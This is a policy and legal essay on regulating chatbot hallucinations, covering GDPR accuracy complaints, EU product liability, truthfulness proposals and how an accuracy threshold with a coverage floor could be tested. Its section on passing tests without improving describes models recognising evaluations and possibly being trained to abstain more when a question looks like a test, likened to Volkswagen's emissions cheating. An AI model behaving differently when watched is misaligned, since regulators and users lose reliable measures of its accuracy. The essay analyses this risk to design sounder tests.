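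OpenAI's answer reflects how language models work, since they do not store birthdays in a list that an engineer can edit. A lawyer for noyb argued that the technology has to follow the law. On that view, the accuracy principle is a technology-forcing rule for chatbots, although the EU first adopted it in 1995 with ordinary records in mind.

Italy's regulator had been more flexible. In April 2023 it told OpenAI to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. The erasure option allowed OpenAI to comply by narrowing what its product covered instead of improving it.

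The second complaint is Holmen's. ChatGPT's story about the murders also contained true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). Besides the fine, noyb wanted Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the story and adjust the model to "eliminate inaccurate results". Read literally, this would require a zero error rate, as China's first draft did. A regulator could ask for less under the words "every reasonable step".

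By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about a person, and it no longer called him a murderer. Web search is a better remedy than blocking his name, and it probably helps many people who have never complained. But Holmen's complaint cannot have caused the change, which came first. The Austrian complaint may have contributed, though OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to add web search.

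noyb objects that the false data may still be inside the model. For an invented story this is a weak argument. As Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, explains, a hallucination is new content and not a copy of a mistake in the training data. The model may contain no murder story to delete, only a tendency to make up biographies. Deleting one person's data would not cure that tendency, whereas a model that abstained more often when it knew little about someone would be safer for everyone.

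### Are hallucinations personal data?

The GDPR's accuracy rule applies to a hallucination about someone only if the hallucination is personal data. The law defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to an identifiable person. A false entry in a credit file clearly qualifies, since the right to correct errors would otherwise be pointless. But it would be odd if a politician could demand corrections to a comic sketch that a user had asked a chatbot to write. Jansen thinks whether output qualifies depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. This test resembles the question in the Walters case, and it would similarly bring more output under the law as people come to trust chatbots more.

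OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In May 2024 a joint task force of European data protection regulators said such measures help avoid misunderstandings but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. This is the closest European regulators have come to a joint position on hallucinations, but the task force's views were only preliminary and it could not order OpenAI to do anything.

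### Two complaints and no decision

Both complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one country deals mainly with that country's regulator, and the Irish commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. The last entry in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the Austrian complaint, is from January 2025, when the Irish regulator passed the case to a complaints unit. noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

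Italy is the only country to have fined OpenAI over the launch of ChatGPT. Its regulator imposed a €15m penalty in November 2024, and the Court of Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that Italy should have handed the case to Ireland once OpenAI had an office there. The alleged breaches concerned the legal basis for training, privacy information, a data leak, age checks and OpenAI's failure to run a publicity campaign. None concerned inaccurate answers, so the fine would have put little pressure on OpenAI to reduce hallucinations even if it had been upheld.

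European regulators have had more success without fines than with them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. In 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed nearly a year later with more safeguards.

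These cases show that a credible threat to stop a product can work quickly. But the companies already knew how to write a privacy notice or leave out some data. Reducing hallucinations requires research, and a ban until that research succeeded could last for years.

The Irish regulator does not seem to have made accuracy a priority. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of talks with technology companies about their AI products. Its observations on AI have sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. The talks are separate from formal inquiries, so the regulator could still be strict about accuracy in Holmen's case.

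### Which harms the Product Liability Directive covers

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Whether software counted as a product was uncertain under the 1985 law it replaces. Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt. Liability is strict, so a victim only has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

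The directive compensates only for certain kinds of harm. The table applies its list to some possible results of a chatbot's false answers.

| What happens | Is this kind of harm covered? |
|---|---|
| A user takes a dangerous dose of a medicine and falls ill | Yes, as personal injury |
| A false accusation causes a depression that a doctor diagnoses | Yes, if it is medically recognised damage to mental health |
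| Wrong instructions lead a user to wipe the family's photos | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| Wrong tax advice leads to a penalty | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A false accusation costs someone a job or a good name | No, unless it also causes one of the harms above |
| A false accusation costs a company its customers | No, because only people can claim |

A victim with a covered injury can also recover income lost because of it. But someone who loses only reputation or income has no claim, which excludes most chatbot disputes so far. Wolf River, the Minnesota solar installer, could not have used the directive, and Holmen could have used it only if the false story had made him ill.

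Even when someone is injured, a company can argue that the harm came from information and not from a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered the case of a reader who was hurt after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The newspaper should have said minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice had nothing to do with the paper as a physical object. The preamble to the new directive also states that information is not a product.

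A victim would reply that a newspaper prints advice that a person wrote, while a chatbot's software produces the advice, so a fault in the software is a fault in the product. This seems the better argument, particularly for a chatbot sold to give medical guidance, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive. If courts reject it, the directive will do little about hallucinations.

### Easier proof and a limited defence

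The victim normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. This would be hard with a language model because even its makers often cannot explain a particular answer. The directive therefore lets a victim with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

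Once Article 15 applies, a breach of it could trigger the presumption about safety rules. A patient injured by a high-risk medical chatbot that fell well below its declared accuracy would then begin a claim in a strong position.

In 2015 the EU's highest court held that a pacemaker could be defective because its series had an unusually high risk of failure, even if nobody had found a fault in that particular device. By analogy, a patient could argue that a chatbot is defective because it has an unusually high error rate on questions about doses, without explaining what went wrong in a particular answer.

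The company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software, this includes knowledge that emerges while the company still controls the product, for instance through updates. The defence will probably not help much with hallucinations, because everybody in the industry knows that models hallucinate. A provider might reply that it could not have predicted the particular false answer, an argument that worked for OpenAI in Georgia. But Germany's highest civil court rejected a similar argument in 1995, after a mineral water bottle with a hidden crack exploded, because the company knew that bottles sometimes crack, even though it could not have found that particular crack.

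The defence also concerns whether a company could have discovered the defect, not whether it could have fixed it, so a provider cannot escape liability merely by showing that no known method prevents hallucinations. In this respect the directive could put more pressure on companies to improve the technology than American courts do when they require the victim to name a workable alternative design.

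A provider would instead argue that its product was never defective, because people should not expect a chatbot to be right every time. A warning could support that argument, but the preamble says that a warning alone does not make a defective product safe. Courts will have to decide how many dangerous errors the public should accept, which amounts to setting an accuracy threshold case by case.

The directive also partly avoids the AI Act's gap between makers and adapters. If a defective model is a component of an adapter's product, the victim can claim against both the maker and the adapter. This gives the maker a reason to improve the model, at least where its errors could injure someone.

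In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered any harm for which national law awards damages, so it could have helped some people who had lost only money or reputation. Victims would still have had to show carelessness, but under certain conditions a court would have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

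People in Holmen's position can still sue under national defamation law or the GDPR. The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and once the victim proves a breach and the resulting harm, the company is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. Holmen could bring such a claim without waiting for the Irish regulator.

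## An accuracy threshold for general-purpose chatbots, worked through

No government limits how often a general-purpose chatbot may be wrong. A maximum error rate would be easy to write into law, but a provider could meet it by making its model decline to answer more often. To force real progress, the law would also have to require the model to answer a minimum share of questions. Someone would then have to choose the questions, check the answers and stop providers from preparing for the test.

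### Two proposals for a duty of truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) found only limited duties of this kind in EU law, for instance in science, education and archives. They worry more about "careless speech", meaning confident answers that are slightly wrong, oversimplified or biased, than about glaring fabrications like the murders in Holmen's case. One careless answer may do no noticeable harm, but millions of them could gradually degrade what a society knows. Suits for damages can do little about this because they need an identifiable victim.

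Wachter and colleagues propose that the makers of both general and specialised models should have a legal duty to minimise careless speech. A provider would have to align its model with the facts and draw on varied, representative sources, instead of repeating whatever appears most often in its training data. It would also have to report publicly on how it does this and consult local people on contentious subjects. No single body, public or private, would decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues care more about how people have investigated, debated and justified a claim than about whether it matches an official list of facts.

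This is a process duty, so it has the same weakness as China's duty to take "effective measures". A provider could publish the reports and hold the consultations without lowering its error rate. The legal precedent that Wachter and colleagues find most promising is narrower than their proposal. In 2013 Germany's highest civil court ruled for a businessman after Google's search box suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" alongside his name. Google had to prevent such suggestions once he complained, but did not have to look for them beforehand. The ruling also depended on the damage to his reputation.

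Evans and colleagues describe more concrete institutions for enforcing their standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that an AI system of the day should have recognised as false. A certifier would test a model before release, and an adjudicator would judge statements that people challenge afterwards. Penalties would rise steeply for statements that any well-informed person would call obviously wrong.

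The judges could be a panel of experts, an open community like Wikipedia's, a prediction market (where people bet on the answer) or people working with other AI systems. Evans and colleagues want the judges to explain at least some of their decisions in detail and to keep revising them. The scheme could start small, as a voluntary label or a condition for selling in an app store. The adjudicator would need a record of what the chatbot said, and the certifier would have to make sure the model on sale is the one it tested.

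Adjudication resembles a lawsuit over one statement. Certification is closer to a performance standard, and an accuracy threshold would be its simplest form.

### Why most tests reward guessing

On a test that gives no credit for abstaining, a model that is only 10% sure should still guess. With one point for a right answer, the guess earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

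They doubt that adding another hallucination test would discourage guessing, since a model that guesses would still win on all the others. Instead, they want the main tests to announce a confidence level, t, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t sure. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a chance p of being right:

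- expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering with 80% confidence then has an expected score of −1 (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while answering with 95% confidence has an expected score of 0.5. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 19 points at t = 0.95.

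Testers need to announce t because, if they kept it secret, a bold model would do best on lenient tests and a cautious one on strict tests. If they announce it, a model can adjust, so the same model could do best on all of them. A regulator could also test one model at several values of t and see whether it becomes more careful as the penalty rises.

A maximum error rate is looser than such a penalty because it limits only the average across all answers. Suppose a model gives 300 answers with 99% confidence and 3 are wrong. It could add 100 answers with only 83% confidence, get 17 of them wrong, and still have an error rate of 5% (20 errors in 400 answers). With a penalty set at t = 0.95, each of those 100 answers would be expected to lose points.

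### Error rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a factual test that penalises wrong guesses. The test consists of difficult questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining.

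The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those on which it abstained. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the questions right and 19% wrong. Its hallucination rate was 51% (19 out of 37), but its error rate, which counts only the questions it answered, was 23% (19 out of 82).

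The table converts scores from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and, for the oldest model, from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The conversion ignores partly correct answers. The last two models were tested on a harder version, from which the company had removed questions that most models could answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Coverage |
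|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (around January 2026) | 54% | 41% | 43% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 63% | 19% | 23% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 50% | 7.5% | 13% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (harder version, autumn 2026) | 68% | 22% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (harder version, autumn 2026) | 58.5% | 4.5% | 7% | 63% |

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Google's models have changed a great deal since then, mostly by abstaining more often. But Gemini 4 Carbon also got more questions right than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on a harder test, so Google did not just give up correct answers to avoid wrong ones. Google made these changes without any legal limit on errors.

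Competition has not pushed every provider in the same direction. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right but also got 22% wrong. Its successor and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places for accuracy in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That accuracy measure treats a wrong answer no worse than an abstention. By contrast, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of only 4% on the harder version, but its overall score was no higher than 46, which implies that it answered at most about half of the questions.

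The company's main ranking now partly follows Kalai and colleagues' recommendation. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in its overall index and a low hallucination rate 5%. Even that 5% can reward a model for withholding its weakest answers. Suppose a model gets 630 of 1,000 questions right and 190 wrong, and then stops giving its 100 weakest answers, of which 30 were right. Its accuracy falls from 63% to 60%, which lowers its index score by 0.3 points, but its hallucination rate falls from 51% to 30%, which raises the score by about 1.1 points.

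There is less evidence about everyday use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested the model on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader with web access look for mistakes. About 4.8% of the reasoning version's responses contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for an earlier model, o3. Human checkers agreed with the grader on only 75% of the claims, although OpenAI thought the grader had caught errors that the people missed. Both models are now old, but a regulator would have the same problem, because nobody can reliably enforce a 5% limit if the checkers disagree about one claim in four.

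### What a 5% limit would do

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 correctly and 300 incorrectly, and a new law caps the error rate at 5%. The provider makes the model answer only the 400 questions for which its confidence is highest.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 380 |
| Wrong | 300 | 20 |
| Abstains | 0 | 600 |
| Error rate | 30% | 5% |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% |

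The model complies without having learned anything, and users get 320 fewer correct answers and 280 fewer wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, users are slightly worse off. They are better off if a wrong answer does at least 1.15 times as much harm. Wrong answers to medical questions easily do that much harm, but bad suggestions about what to watch on television may not. So this kind of compliance can help users, even though the model is only answering fewer questions and the technology has not improved.

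A coverage floor, meaning a minimum share of questions that the model has to answer, changes what the provider must do.

| Rule | Most errors allowed | Right answers needed | What has to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit, no floor | 5% of answers given | No minimum | Nothing |
| 5% limit, 60% floor | 30 in 600 | 570 | The model's sense of which answers it knows |
| 5% limit, 80% floor | 40 in 800 | 760 | Its knowledge, by at least 60 questions |

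The model already has 700 right answers, so it could meet the 60% floor if it were better at separating them from its wrong ones. With perfect separation, it could give all 700 right answers and 36 wrong ones, for a coverage of almost 74%. A floor above that would require more right answers. Whether the law is technology-forcing therefore depends on the floor as much as on the 5% error limit.

A regulator could raise the minimum accuracy to 80% in steps. If it required 80% immediately and no provider could reach that level, it would have to ban every chatbot or back down.

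The floor should exclude questions that a model usually has no way to answer, such as a private person's birthday. The model should abstain on these, and counting them towards the floor would reward it for inventing answers. The regulator would need one set of questions for the floor and another that the model should decline, as China has in its tests of refusals. It would also have to define what qualifies as an answer, so that vague replies do not count towards the floor.

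### How many questions, and which ones?

Even a test run honestly can give the wrong result by chance. If a model's true error rate is exactly 5%, it will get more than 20 of 400 sampled answers wrong, and so fail, about 44% of the time. If its true rate is 6%, it will still pass nearly a quarter of the time.

The regulator has to decide whether it is worse to pass a model that should fail or to fail one that should pass. If it wants to be 95% sure of failing any model with a true error rate above 5%, it can allow at most 12 errors in 400 answers, a measured rate of 3%. With 10,000 answers, it could allow a measured rate of about 4.6%, but somebody would have to check all 10,000 for each model, and providers release new models every few weeks.

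Models also give different answers to the same question. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. This is a demanding standard, since a model that gets a question right 99.9% of the time still has almost a 10% chance of at least one mistake in 100 attempts. The title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests that a chatbot's answer may also change from one day to the next. A certificate would therefore have to cover an error rate, because no test could guarantee that a particular user gets a correct answer.

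The choice of questions matters even more than their number. Suppose a model's error rate is 2% on common questions and 30% on obscure ones. If 10% of the test questions are obscure, the overall error rate is 4.8% and the model passes a 5% limit. If 20% are obscure, the rate is 7.6% and the same model fails. A legislature that writes the 5% limit into law but lets a committee choose the questions is therefore letting the committee decide how strict the law is.

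The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news, but this included poor sourcing. About 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy.

An average based on typical use would also hide rare but serious errors. Few people ask about Holmen, so a chatbot could falsely call him a murderer every time without noticeably changing its error rate. A limit meant to protect people like him would need a separate test of what the chatbot says about private individuals.

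### How providers could pass without improving

Developers often train models on text from the internet, which includes test questions. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 school arithmetic problems that closely resembled those in a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the public ones. The leading models scored about the same on both.

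Making some questions public does not seem to have distorted the results on AA-Omniscience much. Artificial Analysis compared scores on the public and private questions across 86 models and found them almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have done better on those. But providers could sell their models whatever the score, and a legal threshold would give them a much stronger reason to cheat.

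A provider can also submit many versions and publish only the best result. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, before it released Llama 4. A model with a true error rate of 6% passes the 400-answer test just under one time in four. If the provider can enter four equally good versions, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. A regulator could reduce this advantage by limiting the number of attempts and publishing every result.

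The hardest problem is that a model may recognise the test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but training could teach a model to abstain more often when a question looks like a test, even if the developer never intended this.

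The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose could make tests even easier to detect. Ordinary users do not tell a chatbot that it will lose nine points for a mistake, so including this statement would reveal a test as clearly as a still steering wheel did to Volkswagen's software. The regulator should therefore also ask some of the questions without it.

Hidden questions solve part of the problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to unpublished test sets in September to prevent gaming, and by October 60% of its index depended on private questions or answers. But testing a model through its provider's online service means sending the questions to the provider's computers, so they stay secret only if the provider does not look for them. New questions for each round would help but add expense. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test. The British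 fact-checking charity Full Fact favours openness, and its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* announces a test of leading models that anyone can examine.

Testing answers sampled from real use, like testing cars on the road, would give the model no test to detect and would show what people actually ask. But inspectors would have to read private conversations or rely on the provider to remove personal details. They would also have to check long answers without a correct version to compare them with. Providers would be hard to compare too, because a chatbot popular with doctors gets harder questions than one popular with schoolchildren.

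The two methods work best together. A regulator could use hidden questions to compare providers, then sample the same kinds of question from real conversations. If a model made far more errors in the conversations than in the test, the regulator would have reason to investigate. A similar gap, between emissions in the laboratory and on the road, exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel tests.

### Could more accurate models do more harm?

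*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) warns of an "accuracy paradox". As chatbots become more accurate, people may trust them more and check them less, so the remaining errors do more damage. Developers who focus on accuracy may also neglect other faults, such as flattering the user, oversimplifying or implying that experts agree when they do not. Li and colleagues still want accuracy to improve, but along with clearer signs of uncertainty and more oversight.

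Greater accuracy can paradoxically increase total harm if people check answers less often. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, while the share of its answers that people act on without checking rises from 10% to 50%. Out of 100 answers, people would act on 2.5 unchecked errors instead of 2, but also on 47.5 unchecked correct answers instead of 8. Total harm rises only if unchecked use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, which here means more than fourfold, and even then the benefits may outweigh the harm.

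Evans and colleagues considered a similar problem. They accepted that trusted systems might cause rare but large harms, and recommended extra checks where the stakes are high. This seems better than keeping chatbots unreliable so that people stay alert. The point about other faults is harder to dismiss, because a model can mislead with statements that are all true. An error limit would not prevent this, and pressure to meet the limit might lead a provider to pay less attention to it.

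### Contested facts

Some questions have no settled answer, such as how much minimum wages affect employment. Evans and colleagues would let a model take either side if it expressed suitable doubt, and would penalise overconfidence. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. A model could still report settled facts about a dispute, such as what economists said in a survey.

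An accuracy threshold could avoid most disputes by using only questions with settled answers, but official opinion is sometimes wrong. Evans and colleagues mention a health agency that wanted its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. A test based on official advice at that time might have counted the correct answer as an error.

Ordinary mistakes in the test matter too. When Artificial Analysis updated its factual test in October, it revised some ambiguous or erroneous questions. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would have a measured error rate of 2%, which is two-fifths of what a 5% limit allows. Providers would need a quick way to challenge a question.

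### Free speech and official truth

The US Constitution might block a general threshold. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. Four of the six justices in the majority reasoned that a statement does not lose its protection merely because it is false. The government can still punish fraud and defamation, but these require more than falsehood, usually some harm and some fault. An accuracy threshold would penalise a provider for false statements even if they harmed nobody.

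A provider would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, the Florida judge in the suit against Character.AI was not ready to accept this. Even if a model has no right to speak, the company that builds it may have that right, and the model's users may have a right to receive information.

Courts have also protected publishers whose information was dangerously wrong. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might count as a product too. An accuracy threshold would therefore have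 a better chance in court for a chatbot that calculates doses, which looks more like a chart, than for one that discusses history, which looks more like a book.

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model must answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". If a vendor breaks these terms and does not correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

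Much of this resembles what Evans et al. and Kalai et al. recommend. But the order sets no error rate and names no test. The guidance that followed in December 2025 mainly required vendors to supply documents and give users a way to report problems, so neither does much to measure truthfulness.

The order also shows how politics can affect a definition of truth. It treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as examples of ideology that can distort a model's answers. Americans disagree about whether these terms describe real phenomena and how common those are, which is partly a factual question. Another president could keep the requirement to seek the truth and replace the examples with their opposites. A provider that wants government contracts might adjust its model each time the examples change, or avoid the subjects.

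Evans and colleagues feared that politicians would capture the bodies that judge truth and use them for censorship or propaganda. Independent judges would help but would not remove the political pressure. Fox News lost trust among Trump's supporters when it called the 2020 election for Biden, and a testing body that contradicted a large part of the public might lose trust too. One suggestion is to have several standards, including a strict one for systems that mostly avoid controversial claims. A law could also exclude controversial claims from its test and cover only plain errors. This would protect people from most of the falsehoods in the lawsuits so far, which concern criminal records and other facts that someone can look up.

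### Limits for single uses and binding error rates

A threshold is easier to set for a product that does one thing. In 2018 American regulators approved an AI system that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Before the main trial, its developer had agreed that the system must detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It achieved about 87% and 91%. Some photographs were not good enough to use, so the trial also measured coverage. The system gave a result for 96% of patients.

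This worked because every patient got the same test and specialists could establish the right answer. A chatbot that answers questions about medicine doses could face a similar trial, with a low limit on dangerous errors and a minimum share of questions it must answer. This requirement would mostly not apply to general chatbots, because their providers do not sell them as medical products, even though people use them that way. A regulator could partly fix this by applying the limit to any chatbot that answers dosing questions. Some providers would then stop their chatbots from answering them, and whether this made people safer would depend on where those people looked for advice instead.

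Another option is to let providers choose their own error rate but hold them to it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general thought this figure was probably inaccurate and investigated under the state's consumer protection law. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. It agreed to explain what any such figures it advertised meant and how it had calculated them, or to have an independent auditor confirm them. It also had to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

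The advertised figure would have been very hard to prove. To be 95% sure that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000, testers would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

The settlement required honesty about the error rate but did not set a minimum level of performance, and a company could comply by publishing no figure. A stronger law would make every provider publish its error rate and coverage on the same independent test, and let customers claim compensation if the product performed clearly worse than the published figures. American courts are generally more willing to accept a duty to disclose facts about a product than a restriction on speech, although providers would probably dispute whether the test was fair.

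If error rates were published, operators could also choose a model that suits their use. Based on the autumn 2026 figures, a clinic whose chatbot answers patients directly might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon for its 7% error rate. A research firm whose staff check every answer might accept Claude Fable 5.1's 24% error rate in return for 90% coverage.
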